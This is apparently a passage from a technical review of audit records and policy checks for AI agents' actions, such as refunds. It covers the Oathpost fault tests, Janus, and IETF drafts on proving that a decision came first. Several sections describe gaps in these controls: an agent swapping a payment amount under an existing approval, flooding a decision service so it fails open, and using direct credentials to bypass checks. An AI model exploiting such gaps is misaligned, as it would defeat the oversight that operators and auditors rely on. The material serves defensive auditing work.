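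The most important limit is that whoever owns the database can remove its protections or empty it. The study's second ledger was independent of the harness, but one team ran both. A company that kept such a ledger on its own servers would be well protected against faulty software but hardly at all against its own managers. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a dishonest record-keeper from within one trust domain (a set of systems under one party's control). An investigator can at best look for contradictions with records that someone else keeps.

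In the GPT-5.5 runs, the model provider kept its own copy of the calls, which the team retrieved within 24 hours. On the first three harnesses, all 708 copies matched the proxy's log byte for byte. An operator can't rewrite the provider's copy, so the provider is the closest the study has to a fully independent writer. But it returned copies of only about 73% of the calls from the other two harnesses, and its records cover the conversation with the model, not whether a payment went through.

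### Timing and authorship compared

Dai and colleagues are right that no timestamp can correct a record that was false from the start, but their own ledger also depends on timing. It exposes later edits because it copied the harness's log as the harness wrote it, and omissions because it recorded the traffic as it happened. An independent party that copied aider's log the next morning would have copied the invented paragraph too.

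The study's tasks also favour its conclusion. Repairing a program raises questions about what the agent did, and a second account can answer many of them. None of the tasks required anyone's permission, so the study did not test whether a second writer can show that an authorisation came before the action. Sometimes it can. If the shop includes its refund policy in the text it sends to the model, a proxy will record the policy before the refund. But if a manager approves refunds in some other system, the proxy will record the refund at 14:02:15 and not whether the approval came before or after it.

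Several things could go wrong with the refund record, and the two safeguards deal with different ones.

| What goes wrong | Early record in an outsider's hands | Independent writer's account |
|---|---|---|
| The operator edits the record a week later | Exposes the edit | Exposes it only if the edit concerns something the writer recorded |
| The operator writes the permission after the refund | Exposes the lack of an earlier permission | Usually no help |
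| The harness leaves the refund out of its log | No help | Exposes the missing refund |
| The harness logs an identity check that never ran | Preserves the false entry | Exposes it, if the writer covers identity checks |
| The agent pays 540 dollars on a permission for 450 | Establishes the permission | Establishes the payment |
| The operator stops recording one payment route and later says it was never covered | Establishes what the operator promised to record | Establishes that the agent used the route |

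The last two problems need both safeguards, because each safeguard supplies only half of the comparison. Sardianos and colleagues are mainly concerned with a harmful act spread across so many interchangeable agents that no single one appears to have caused it, but two parts of their design would help with the unrecorded payment route. Before the agents start work, the operator publishes a signed list of the channels it will record and the known ones it won't. Software outside the agents then records every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and task delegation. It numbers the entries in each channel, so if entry 18 follows entry 16, anyone can see that one is missing. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that the operator never promised to collect from evidence that has disappeared. The design is still untested, and investigators can learn nothing from the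 numbering about a channel that the operator left off the list.

For refunds, the payment processor could supply both halves by requiring the custodian's receipt before it pays and signing its own receipt afterwards. The drawback is that a shop could not make refunds while its custodian was offline.

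## Oathpost: a decision service that answers only after storing its record

If every refund has to wait until its record is in storage, a storage failure also stops refunds. In November 2026, Shaw examined this trade-off in *No Decision Without a Record*, using Oathpost, software Shaw wrote to check AI agents' actions before they happen. Oathpost allows an action only after a record of the decision is safely on disk. Shaw deliberately broke its parts one at a time to see whether it would release any decision without a record, and also measured the delay caused by waiting for storage.

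### The path of one request

Oathpost's core is a policy decision point, a service that compares each proposed action with the organisation's policy and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person first". A client library inside the agent's program queries the service before every tool call and acts on the answer.

For the 450-dollar refund, the library sends the amount, the agent's role and an operation id, a number unique to this request. The service checks that it has the current policy version and looks up how many calls the agent has made recently. It then evaluates the policy with two separate programs, which must agree, and checks whether someone has switched the agent off and whether the refund has any approval it needs. Next it adds the decision to the shop's hash chain, stored in a PostgreSQL database. It writes its reply only after the database has confirmed the new entry. If any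 step fails, including the database confirmation, it returns the error code 503 ("service unavailable") and no decision.

To add an entry, the service locks the end of the chain, checks that the entry isn't already there, computes the new hash, inserts the record and marks it as the newest. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so without the lock, two simultaneous decisions would both be recorded with the same predecessor's hash. Before confirming the insert, the database forces its own log of changes to disk so that it can recover the entry after a crash.

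For each role, the operator chooses what the client library does when no decision arrives. In a fail-closed role, the library refuses the call. In a fail-open role, it first writes a gap marker to the local disk, recording that the call had no decision, and then lets the call run. A separate setting determines whether a role must obey the policy (enforcing) or may act against it (observing). For an observing role, the service only records what it would have decided, which is useful for trying out a new policy.

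### Five properties of a complete record

Shaw tested five properties.

| Property | What it means for the refund |
|---|---|
| Answer recorded | If the shop's software received a decision, the chain has exactly one record of it, with the same outcome |
| Single record | The request has no second decision record |
| No phantom record | Someone really sent the request behind each decision record |
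| Chain intact | The entry numbers have no gaps and every hash matches |
| Fail mode honoured | An enforcing, fail-closed refund runs only after a recorded permission; an observing, fail-open one leaves a decision record or a gap marker |

The first property is the central one. Let *r* be a request, *C* the chain and *e* the record that the service named in its answer. Then

$$\text{out}(r) = \text{decision}(e) \implies |\{x \in C : x = e\}| = 1 \;\land\; \text{op}(e) = \text{op}(r) \;\land\; \text{eff}(e) = \text{told}(r)$$

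The left side means that the client received a decision. The right side means that the record occurs in the chain exactly once, has the request's operation id, and contains the decision the client received. For example, if the shop's software received "allow" with record 912, then record 912 must be in the chain, belong to this refund, and contain "allow".

This is a narrower kind of completeness than an auditor would like, since it covers only requests that reached the service. But it can be tested, because the clients know what they received. Since a log can't establish on its own what it should contain, Shaw's test program kept a separate list of every request and answer and compared it with the chain after each run.

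### Thirteen faults

Each run lasted 75 seconds, with about 30 requests per second. Half the requests came from an enforcing, fail-closed role and half from an observing, fail-open one. In most runs the fault began after 20 seconds and ended after 40. The 13 faults included a database crash, a frozen database, a broken network connection, full storage and a crash of the decision service itself. There were 70 runs and 155,946 requests in total, with five runs for each fault and five without a fault.

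Every decision the client program received was in the chain. The program found no request with two records and no record without a request, and all 70 chains passed verification. The table gives totals over five runs for some of the faults. "Late" decisions are those that took more than two seconds, the longest the client library will wait.

| Fault | Decisions received | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Late |
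|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database frozen | 8,536 | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Database slowed by 100 ms per round trip | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Record storage full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision service killed three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Store of call counters killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
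| All 70 runs | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

The full-storage runs show the rule most clearly. The service kept making decisions for a few seconds, until it had used up the last 512 kilobytes, and then refused every request. When Shaw freed some space, it resumed within about a second.

When the store of call counters failed, the service, unlike with other faults, refused only the enforcing role and continued to decide for the observing one. It treated the missing counts as zero and marked the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of passed. An auditor can therefore see that the service did not check the agent's rate limit at that moment, rather than being misled by a false pass.

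The result is good evidence that the design has no common flaw, but it doesn't give a failure rate. A decision is at risk only in the fraction of a second around a failure, and there were just five failures of most kinds. Shaw is therefore right not to treat the 125,112 decisions as independent trials, which would put the chance of a missing record below about 1 in 40,000, with 95% confidence.

### The control that lost seven decisions

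A checker may find no errors because it cannot detect them. To test for this, Shaw repeated the database crash with one setting changed, so that PostgreSQL confirmed each entry before forcing it to disk. The decision service still waited for the confirmation.

This time, seven decisions that had reached clients were missing from the chain, and each of the five runs lost at least one. All seven had arrived within a tenth of a second of the command that killed the database. Five runs with the normal setting lost none. If the setting made no difference, the probability that the five runs with losses would all be the ones with the changed setting would be 1 in 252.

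All five chains still verified because the missing entries were the newest ones. If one of the seven missing entries had been the refund, the shop's software would have had a permission with a record number and the customer would have had the money, but nothing in the database would have suggested that a record was missing.

PostgreSQL's documentation warns against this setting when a client will act outside the database on the assumption that the database has saved its data permanently. An auditor should therefore ask for the value of `synchronous_commit` as well as read the software that waits for the commit. On Shaw's machine, the unsafe setting was barely faster, so an operator would have little reason to choose it.

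### A list of decisions, not of actions

The faults did cause errors in the other direction. In 287 cases the chain contained a decision but the client got no answer, and in one more the database saved the entry but the service returned an error. And 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit. Shaw's test program waited up to ten seconds for these, but the real client library would already have timed out.

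Together these make up 4,836 of about 125,400 decision records, or 3.9%. The share would be far lower in ordinary operation, since the runs without a fault produced none. But outages are when auditors are most likely to need the log.

Suppose the shop's software requests a decision on the refund at 14:02:10 and the database freezes. At 14:02:12 the library times out and, in a fail-closed role, refuses the refund. At 14:02:15 the database recovers and the service stores its decision to allow the refund. An auditor who treats permissions as payments will then count a refund that the shop did not make.

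In a fail-open role, the same delay is more awkward because it makes a late authorisation look like a prior one in the chain. The library lets the refund run at 14:02:12, and the service stores its permission three seconds later. An auditor could discover this from the gap marker on the client's disk, but only if they knew to look for it.

Shaw suggests two remedies. The client could send its deadline with the request, so that the service refuses to record a decision once the deadline has passed. The client could also link each gap marker to the decision it stopped waiting for. The tested version included neither. Sending the deadline would make the overlap rarer, but a small window would remain, because no protocol can make storing the record and confirming it to the client happen at the same instant over a network that may fail.

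### Tests through the client library

To find out what agents would do, Shaw ran 17,810 calls through the real library and killed the database, the decision service or the counter store partway through. The library refused 364 calls from the enforcing, fail-closed role. Every call from that role that ran had exactly one recorded permission.

Every call from the observing, fail-open role ran. Of these, 103 had a gap marker and no decision record, because the database or the decision service was down. Another 65 had both a gap marker and a decision record, because the decision service was too slow after the counter store failed. Adding separate totals for checked and unchecked calls would count those 65 twice.

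These results depend on operators changing a default setting. Oathpost fails open by default, even for enforcing roles, as *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) confirms. If the shop tells Oathpost to enforce its refund policy and changes nothing else, its agents will pay refunds without any policy check whenever the decision service is unavailable. An auditor who reads only that a role is "enforcing" could easily miss this default.

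### An honest operator, and actions that never arrive

The experiment tests Oathpost against accidents, and Shaw assumes that the operator, the database and the decision service are all honest. A dishonest administrator could delete the newest entries, as the crash did. Oathpost signs checkpoints over its chain from time to time, but in the exported chains up to several hundred of the newest events had no checkpoint yet. At 30 requests per second, 300 events are ten seconds of activity. Giving the newest hash to an outside party would shorten that exposure, by an amount that depends on how often this happened, but the study didn't test this.

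The tests also stopped the database program but didn't cut the computer's power, so they don't show whether the disk had actually saved the data it reported as saved. Only the first property had a control designed to break it. Shaw wrote both Oathpost and the checker, so a mistaken assumption could have affected both. Others can recount the results from the published data but can't recompute the hashes, because the data don't include the chains.

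The largest gap is any action taken without a request to the service. If the shop's agent has a password for the payment system and uses it directly, Oathpost records nothing. This can also happen by accident. In the companion study, Shaw found that one of Oathpost's own connections to agents sometimes failed to call the decision service, which left no decision record.

### What the waiting costs

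One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second over five repetitions (range 19.4 to 63.9), with 99% of the answers arriving within half a second. The median rate would be about five million decisions a day, far more than most shops need for refunds. But a company with 300 agents that each make a tool call every five seconds would exceed it.

The limit comes from the lock on the chain. Each new entry holds the lock for about 13 milliseconds, so one chain can accept at most

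$$\frac{1000}{13} \approx 77 \text{ entries per second}$$

Adding more programs that write to the same chain hardly increases throughput, because they have to take turns. Each customer has a separate chain, and four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

Of the 13 milliseconds, Shaw attributes only about 2.5 to the forced disk write and estimates 4.5 for four exchanges between the service and the database. The remaining six probably go to formatting and hashing the record, although the study didn't time this separately. Reducing the number of exchanges would therefore help more than a faster disk. When each exchange took an extra 100 milliseconds, the service completed only about one decision per second.

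All of the tests ran on one Windows laptop that was also in ordinary use, with the database in a virtual machine. The speeds certainly depend on the machine, but the lack of missing records probably doesn't.

### Beshane's receipts

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no engineering can avoid the wait for storage. If a service answers before it has written a durable record, there is always an interval when the action can go ahead while the evidence exists only in memory, and a crash then destroys the evidence. A faster queue shortens the interval but doesn't remove it. Beshane had earlier described an asynchronous design, with performance figures that the released prototype did not reproduce, and then rebuilt the system around this constraint.

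The new version, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, lets the caller choose whether the service waits for the disk before answering. It waits in its two synchronised modes, but in its buffered mode it answers after handing the record to the operating system. In every mode the caller gets a signed receipt stating whether the record was durable when the service answered. A client who keeps the receipt can later ask the operator for the matching record. Such requests would have exposed the seven losses in Oathpost's control, which could not be detected from the chain alone.

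In Beshane's tests, the buffered mode handled 27,193 requests per second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Forcing each record to disk reduced the rate to about 242 per second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. Adding worker threads didn't raise this rate, because records again had to be processed one at a time. The median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to 16 with four and 32 with eight.

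Beshane's and Shaw's tests differ too much to show that this prototype is four times as fast as Oathpost. Beshane timed a component inside a single program on an Apple M4 Pro, with one simple text-matching policy and no network. Each thread also waited for its last request to finish before sending another, so the load fell whenever the disk was slow. Shaw timed a complete web service with two policy engines and a separate database, kept sending requests on a fixed schedule, and counted only rates at which nearly all the answers came quickly.

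The disks differ too. Forcing a line of text into a local file took about 0.09 milliseconds on Shaw's laptop, while each synchronised record took about 4 milliseconds on the Mac. Computers vary in how they handle a request to force data to disk, and some may report success before the data is stored, so comparisons are more useful within each study than between them. Waiting for the disk cut the throughput of Beshane's small component by a factor of 112. In Oathpost, the forced write was a minor part of an already high overhead.

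### How Janus holds an action back

Oathpost's client library requests permission and then runs the action itself, so the rule holds only if the agent's program uses the library properly. Janus, the system that Arslan tested on loan applications, can enforce the order from outside the program. The agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and a proxy sits between them. When the agent requests a payment, the proxy holds the request in an outbox. Janus stores the proposal, the decision and finally a record that it is about to release the payment. The tool receives the request only after all three are stored, and doesn't receive it at all if Janus refuses.

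The proxy may deliver a request twice if something crashes during the release. Janus gives each payment a key that would let the receiver detect a repeat, but the proxy doesn't yet pass that key on. A payment service behind the proxy could therefore pay the same refund twice.

Arslan killed the program that coordinates the workflow steps at every transition between them, 144 times in one arrangement and 81 in another, and the workflows always resumed and reached the correct outcome. A longer test killed the log writer repeatedly for 72 hours, and all 81,033 recoveries left the log intact. However, an acknowledgement guarantees only that a record is on one disk. When Arslan killed the main copy during a stream of writes and switched to a backup, one acknowledged write in 40 was missing, presumably because the backup was slightly behind. The log still verified despite the loss, as it did in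 Oathpost's control.

With one workflow at a time, the check and the stored record together added a median of 5.39 milliseconds. With eight at once and 2,000 workflows already in the log, they added 13.46. With 64 at once, seven of fourteen runs exceeded the 25-millisecond limit Arslan had set, and with 256 the median was 65.9. Writing the log was not the bottleneck. Janus forces many entries to disk together, and at its best it wrote well over 100,000 events per second. Shaw proposes similar batching for Oathpost, so that decisions would still wait for the disk but would share the wait. However, Arslan warns that the virtual disk in these speed tests may have confirmed writes it had not made. Oathpost's database ran on the same brand of container software, so its 2.5 milliseconds may deserve the same caution.

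Arslan also found that Janus tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step, not to the exact proposal. An agent could ask for approval of a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while it waited, and then use the approval for the larger sum. Every record was in the right order, and Janus's audit accepted them all. The first repair left five similar loopholes, which later versions closed. An auditor therefore has to check that the approval was for the exact payment made, as well as that it came first.

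### The case for letting the action run

Many systems make the opposite choice, often for good reasons. At PayPal, a single gateway handles the company's traffic to AI models, including more than 2,000 simultaneous customer phone calls. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway's access rules and data protection fail closed, while its monitoring fails open. The gateway refuses a request if it can't check whether the caller may use a model, but it lets a call continue if it can't send its usage measurements. Cutting off thousands of customers because a statistics server is down would do more harm than a gap in the statistics.

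This split is useful because it separates permission from recording. In Oathpost, a fail-open role that gets no answer loses both the policy check and the decision record, while PayPal's gateway can lose some records and still enforce its access rules. But failing open makes losses easy to overlook. The gateway's first, in-memory queue for usage records lost data silently, and Sasidharan and colleagues replaced it with the proxy's own access log.

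NovaFabric, a recorder for AI agents, is meant to make such losses visible. By default, it is designed never to stop the agent, so it drops events when it can't keep up (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). It notes in a separate health file that events were dropped, and the seal on the finished record also covers that file. An auditor can then see that the record has gaps, but not what was in them. An optional strict mode rejects overlapping recordings rather than recording them at lower quality.

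Some other designs let actions proceed before a record is stored. Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, holds its decision log in memory between periodic uploads and discards the oldest entries when the memory is full. *No Decision Without a Record* describes a system called Tracekit, which lets the operator choose how to handle each type of tool. When Tracekit can't sign a record, it blocks some tools but lets others run and adds a signed gap record later.

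Gap markers are imperfect evidence because Oathpost keeps them on the client's disk until the library can deliver them, and a dishonest operator could delete them first. Shaw also didn't test what happens if the client crashes. Failing open gives an attacker a reason to cause an outage, too. Oathpost's service accepts 64 requests at a time per worker and rejects the rest, which the client treats like any other failure. An agent under an attacker's control could perhaps flood the service and then make an improper refund in a fail-open role. The marker would show that the refund skipped the policy check, but it wouldn't prevent the payment.

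In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted an agent's actions in ten different ways. The most careful version of the software ran at about one-seventh of the speed of a simple fail-open version. A version that added only a check for unauthorised actions was as fast as the fail-open one, and it blocked all 100 unauthorised actions that the fail-open version let through. The slowdown came with the durable records and the recovery features, though the tests did not show how much each contributed.

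When Xu made evidence writes fail, the careful version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. It writes the evidence after sending the action, so some of those actions had probably happened already. For a refund, an employee would have to ask the payment processor before trying again, or risk paying twice. Oathpost avoids some of these cases by checking before the action that storage works, but recording the outcome afterward can still fail.

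Xu concludes that software should make the choice between stopping and proceeding explicit. The shop could sensibly choose differently for each type of action. An order lookup can go ahead with a gap marker, because a lost record does little harm and a blocked lookup annoys a customer. A 450-dollar refund can usually wait a minute for the database to recover. In Oathpost, the shop itself would have to set its refund role to fail-closed, and an auditor should ask to see that setting and the date it was last changed.

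## Draft internet standards: proving that a decision came before its action

An auditor who knows Oathpost can ask to see its settings, but another product may name the same settings differently or not record them. In 2026 several engineers proposed common formats for AI agents' records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including the timestamp protocol RFC 3161. They disagree about whether to write the record before the action, after it or both. A few of them have also worked out what would be needed to prove that the decision came first.

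### The standing of these proposals

All of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit. A draft expires after six months unless its author posts a new version, and it carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". If an IETF working group adopts a draft, it normally gets a new name beginning with "draft-ietf" and may eventually become a numbered RFC. The main drafts on agent records still have their authors' names in place of "ietf", so none of them is an adopted standard. Sharif's audit trail draft is labeled "Standards Track", but this is only the status its author hopes it will reach.

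*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request for an IETF session to set up a working group on the subject. The group would have defined common audit records and a way to pass identifying details from one service to the next, so that an auditor could trace an agent's action back to the person who asked for it. On 6 July the IETF marked the request as declined. The request's history includes no reason, and a refusal may only mean that a proposal needs more preparation. The IETF does not appear to have formed the group since, although some later drafts still refer to it as "proposed".

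A related effort on agent communication, agentproto, did get a session that July. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, attendees strongly agreed that the problem was worth solving. They supported forming a group, but not with the scope as written.

### Recording decisions, including refusals

Most logging software writes a record when an agent does something. Bradley B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, points out that such software records nothing when a permitted action never happens. If the shop's policy refuses a refund, or permits one that the agent never makes, a log of actions doesn't show the decision. B proposes that the authorising service sign a record of every decision, whether it allows or denies the action. B writes that denials are the records people need most often and keep least often. This is a practitioner's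 impression, without figures, but it is plausible because few people think to log something that didn't happen.

According to B, a denial avoids the question of order only if the service that denied the refund could also stop it. In that case, there is no payment for the denial to precede. If the agent can ignore the service, the record could read "denied, 14:02:11" and the payment could still go through at 14:02:15.

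A refund that is waiting for a manager has been neither allowed nor denied. If the software writes a record only when the wait ends, an auditor who finds no record can't tell a pending refund from one that the software lost. B therefore requires a record on entry into every state that someone may later need to know about. If an entry reads "waiting for manager" and no later entry follows, a named party still claims that the refund is waiting. This doesn't show that anyone is working on it, and B states that nothing in the draft would.

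### Four things a record should disclose

B's next proposal is that each decision record, or the rules published with it, should answer four questions.

Suppose a shop's database stores unsigned rows, and its software signs a row whenever an auditor downloads it. On 9 March the auditor downloads a row about a refund on 2 March. The signature verifies, but it attests only to what the ledger contained on 9 March. Only a signature made on 2 March, when the decision was made, would attest to the decision itself. A hash chain doesn't fix this, because it orders only its own entries and the refund payment isn't one of them.

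The record should also disclose what evidence shows that the decision came before the payment, whether the record's producer controls that evidence, and whether the producer can block the payment or only give advice. Oathpost's enforcing and observing roles differ on this last point. If a record omits it, readers may assume that the producer can block the payment.

The fourth concerns deadlines. If a permission reads only "expires at 14:02:40", an auditor can't judge whether the limit was sensible. B calls for a rule published in advance, such as ten times the usual duration. If a refund usually takes three seconds and the service decides at 14:02:10, the rule allows 30 seconds and the permission expires at 14:02:40. An operator whose agent paid at 14:06 can't claim afterwards that the limit had always been five minutes.

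A badly chosen rule can also do harm. B cites a measurement, reported on an IETF mailing list, in which a deadline cut off roughly three quarters of long-running tasks before they could have finished. If the shop applied its 30-second rule to refunds by bank transfer, which may take two days, nearly all of them would look like violations.

All four answers are still statements by the party that made the record. An operator that signs at eight in the evening can write "signed at decision time" as easily as a false date. B's stated aim is only to stop anyone from implying the stronger claim by staying silent. An auditor can at least test an explicit false statement, and a court can hold it against whoever signed it.

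### Correspondence and precedence

Suppose the shop's and the payment processor's records agree on the order number, the customer and the $450 amount. The auditor hashes these shared details on each side and gets the same value, which B calls correspondence. The hashes would also match if the shop had copied the details from the processor's receipt that evening.

Proving that the decision came before the payment also requires either that one observer saw both, or that two records refer to the same operation and a trusted mechanism puts them in order. When the shop and the processor are separate companies, there is usually no single observer, and B describes two mechanisms that could take its place. If a record has neither, B requires it to carry the label "correspondence-only". B argues that without this label, software must either report more than the record proves or report nothing, and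 that in practice it reports too much.

### The causal route

In the causal route, the payment can't happen without a value that the decision created. If nobody could have known that value before the decision, the payment must have come after it, regardless of the timestamps.

B asks only that the value be unpredictable and that the decision produce it. That is enough if the decision service is honest. A dishonest operator could have the service produce a random value at 14:02:10 with no decision behind it, use the value to pay, and write a decision record around it in the evening. The value would have preceded the payment, but the record would not. A small addition closes this gap, which is to make the value a fingerprint of the record:

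$$v = H(D)$$

Here *D* is the full decision record, including the amount, the policy version, the expiry time and a random number that makes *v* impossible to guess.

For the refund, the decision service writes *D* at 14:02:10 and sends the processor a signed token containing *v*, the amount (450 dollars) and the expiry time (14:02:40). The processor checks the signature, amount and expiry, confirms that it has not received *v* before, pays at 14:02:15 and stores *v* with the payment. A month later, the auditor asks the shop for *D*, hashes it and compares the result with the *v* in the processor's records. If they match, *D* existed before the payment, because the shop could not have found a different record with the same fingerprint afterwards. This also guards against an operator who prepares both a permission and a refusal, since the processor holds the fingerprint of only one.

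If the processor accepts *v* more than once, the agent can pay the same 450 dollars three times on one permission. Each payment passes the auditor's test on its own, although the shop permitted 450 dollars and paid out 1,350. B therefore requires that *v* be single-use and that the record format specify this, since otherwise some developers will allow reuse and others won't. To confirm that *v* was used only once, the auditor has to search all the processor's payments for it.

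*Agent Principal Binding* (Bu, 2026), a guide to reviewing the security claims of agent protocols, describes the opposite mistake. Suppose a request for 540 dollars arrives with the token for 450. The processor rightly refuses it but marks *v* as used, so it also refuses the correct request when that arrives. Anyone who could send bad requests could block genuine refunds this way. Bu's solution is to reserve *v*, release it if any check fails, and mark it as used only when the processor is committed to paying.

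If the value never expires, the order is still correct but no longer means much. Suppose the service permits a 450-dollar refund at nine in the morning, the shop lowers its limit to 400 dollars at noon, and the agent uses the old permission at 14:02:15. The decision came before the refund, but also before the rule that would have prevented the refund. An operator could create a stock of permissions every morning and use whichever proved convenient. Causality shows order without a clock, but it doesn't show how much time passed, so B requires the value to be used within a limited interval. Enforcing that interval does require a clock, though it can be the processor's.

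The most basic failure occurs when the processor doesn't require the value. Payments that carry it still have proof of order, but the agent can make other payments without it. Bu gives a similar case, in which an agent has both a valid, narrow permission and a general password for the same system. Checking the permission shows what the agent was allowed to do, but the agent may have used the password instead.

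A processor may also demand the value without checking it properly. Bu ran 22 tests on a public demonstration of IACP, a draft protocol for communication between agents. The demonstration behaved as required in only nine, and its failures included accepting messages with invalid signatures. The result applies to one version of one demonstration, but it is a good reason to test a payment system with a false token before relying on its records.

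### The temporal route

Many processors won't accept tokens from a merchant's decision service. The alternative in B's draft is for both sides to anchor their records independently.

Say the shop gets an outside timestamp of 14:02:12 for its decision record, and the processor gets one of 14:02:20 for its payment record. The decision seems to have come first by eight seconds. But a timestamp gives only the latest time at which a record can have come into existence:

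$$t_{\text{decision}} \le 14{:}02{:}12, \qquad t_{\text{payment}} \le 14{:}02{:}20$$

Both statements would be true if the processor had paid at 14:01:40, half a minute before the decision, and anchored its record late. The auditor needs evidence that the payment came after 14:02:12. In B's terms, the payment time remains the processor's own claim unless the payment system anchors its record at the moment it pays.

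A beacon value in the payment record would show the earliest time the record could have been made. But the newest value available at 14:02:15 dates from 14:02:00, before the shop's timestamp, so it wouldn't prove that the decision came first. The processor could instead copy the shop's timestamp token into its payment record before paying. This would prove the order, but only by making the payment record depend on the decision, as in the causal route.

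B's standard is stricter than many auditors will need. A card processor seldom has a reason to help a shop misdate a single refund, so its clock is decent evidence of the order of events if the shop's timestamp comes from an outside source and the gap between the two times is larger than the clock errors. The second disclosure allows for this, because the record can state that the evidence for the order depends on the processor's clock, and the auditor can decide whether that is good enough.

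### A label that reads "pre-execution"

Sharif's format deals with order mainly through its mandatory phase label. Every system must apply the label "pre-execution" to refusals, referrals to a person, and refusals to let one agent delegate work to another. Sharif argues that a refusal logged only afterwards provides no evidence that anything enforced it.

A wider rule applies to systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. Such a system must write a pre-execution record before it moves money, changes anything outside itself or delegates work. A second record then gives the outcome and should include the first record's identifier. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the 450-dollar refund could comply with the format even if its only record was written after the payment.

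Sharif's procedure for verifying a log doesn't test whether a record's phase label is true. Its seven steps check things such as matching hashes, valid signatures and timestamps that never go backwards. The step for the phase label checks only whether it fits the rules, for instance that a refusal is labelled "pre-execution". If the operator writes the whole session at 20:00, with a permission timestamped 14:02:11 and labelled pre-execution, and a payment timestamped 14:02:15 and labelled post-execution, all seven steps succeed. Sharif's statement that a pre-execution record proves an earlier decision is too strong because it assumes the label is accurate.

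At the higher trust levels, Sharif recommends that something other than the agent write the records, such as a gateway that logs each request before forwarding it. A gateway can determine whether it wrote the record first. Sharif adds that it has no incentive to omit or alter anything, which may be true if an outsider runs it. But in many companies the gateway would belong to the agent's operator, who may well have such an incentive. If the processor stored the pre-execution record's fingerprint when it paid, an outsider could check the label, but the format doesn't specify this step.

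The format also has a smaller ambiguity. It defines the outcome "success" to mean that the action finished as intended, but in a pre-execution record the same word means only that the action was permitted. An auditor who counts successes without checking the phase would count the refund twice, and would count a permitted refund that failed as one that went through.

### The case for evidence after the action

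Emirdag's draft is written for regulators, insurers and courts, who examine the records after the event, know nothing about the system and may get no help from its operator. They mostly want to know what happened, which a permission from 14:02:10 can't show. The draft therefore requires one record for every "material action", such as a payment, a change to a contract or a decision that affects someone's rights. The record shows whether the action was completed, failed, partly completed, reversed or still pending.

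The outside custodian can check the sequence without reading any customer data. In simplified notation, each record has a chain value

$$c_i = H(p_i \,\|\, c_{i-1} \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, a)$$

where $p_i$ is a fingerprint of the record's contents, $t_i$ is the time of the action and *a* identifies the agent. Emirdag writes that a receipt for the record proves who acted, when and what they did. This goes too far on the second point, because the operator supplies $t_i$. The receipt proves what time the operator stated.

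The custodian does know when it admitted the record and can compare that time with the recorded action time. If the shop's records normally reach the custodian within two seconds, a refund record with an action time of 14:02:15 and an admission time of 20:00 would stand out. Emirdag also lists temporal order among the conditions for admission. If that means action times may not run backwards, the shop couldn't insert the record once it had lodged later actions by the same agent.

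Placing a record in outside custody promptly therefore provides much of the protection of an earlier record, because two seconds leave little time to regret a refund and invent a permission for it. It provides less protection against software that writes a false permission automatically. A valid record may also contain no permission, since the list of policies can be empty and details of who delegated authority are optional. Each record also has to wait until the previous one is complete and signed, and the same kind of queue limited Oathpost's speed.

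*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes its form of auditing as "inherently post-hoc" and leaves enforcement out of scope. The user, the agent and the outside service each produce their own records, which are linked by a shared trace number. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, after the request has passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. A single permission at the start wouldn't show which agent went wrong, so someone has to compare what each received with what it passed on.

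Their sample records show, probably by accident, why the order of events needs separate evidence. In one, an agent uses write permission to create a calendar event at 10:00. In another, with the same trace number, the user grants that permission at 10:02, and until then the agent could only read the calendar. The values are placeholders, so this isn't a design flaw. But an auditor who compared the user, the trace number and the permission would find that they all matched. Only the times show that the approval came two minutes late, and whoever wrote each record also supplied its time.

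Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among everyone involved. The architecture also allows an agent to run its own record store, though they note that this requires more trust in the agent's operator.

### Pairing a permission with an outcome

A prior permission and a later outcome record different things, so it makes sense to keep both. Sharif's rule for high-risk systems already requires both within a single log. Both could instead go into an outside log. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed "permit" that records a decision to allow, deny or challenge an action before the request goes out. Munoz and Emirdag both build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture in which an outside service logs signed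 statements and returns receipts. Bu cites this architecture as RFC 9943, so it is much further along in the standards process than either proposal.

A shop could combine Munoz's permits with Emirdag's records, though somebody would first have to write the rules for linking them. The custodian would admit the permit at 14:02:12, the processor would pay at 14:02:15 and store the permit's fingerprint, and the custodian would admit the outcome record at 14:02:17. The auditor could then see that the permit came first and that the payment used it, and could compare the 450 dollars permitted with the amount paid.

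Other drafts address parts of the same problem. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026) defines a receipt that anyone can verify offline, but the receipt on its own can't show whether the payment had already happened when it was signed. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) notes that an existing draft on how agents obtain permission lists what an audit log should contain but doesn't define a signed record of the decision.

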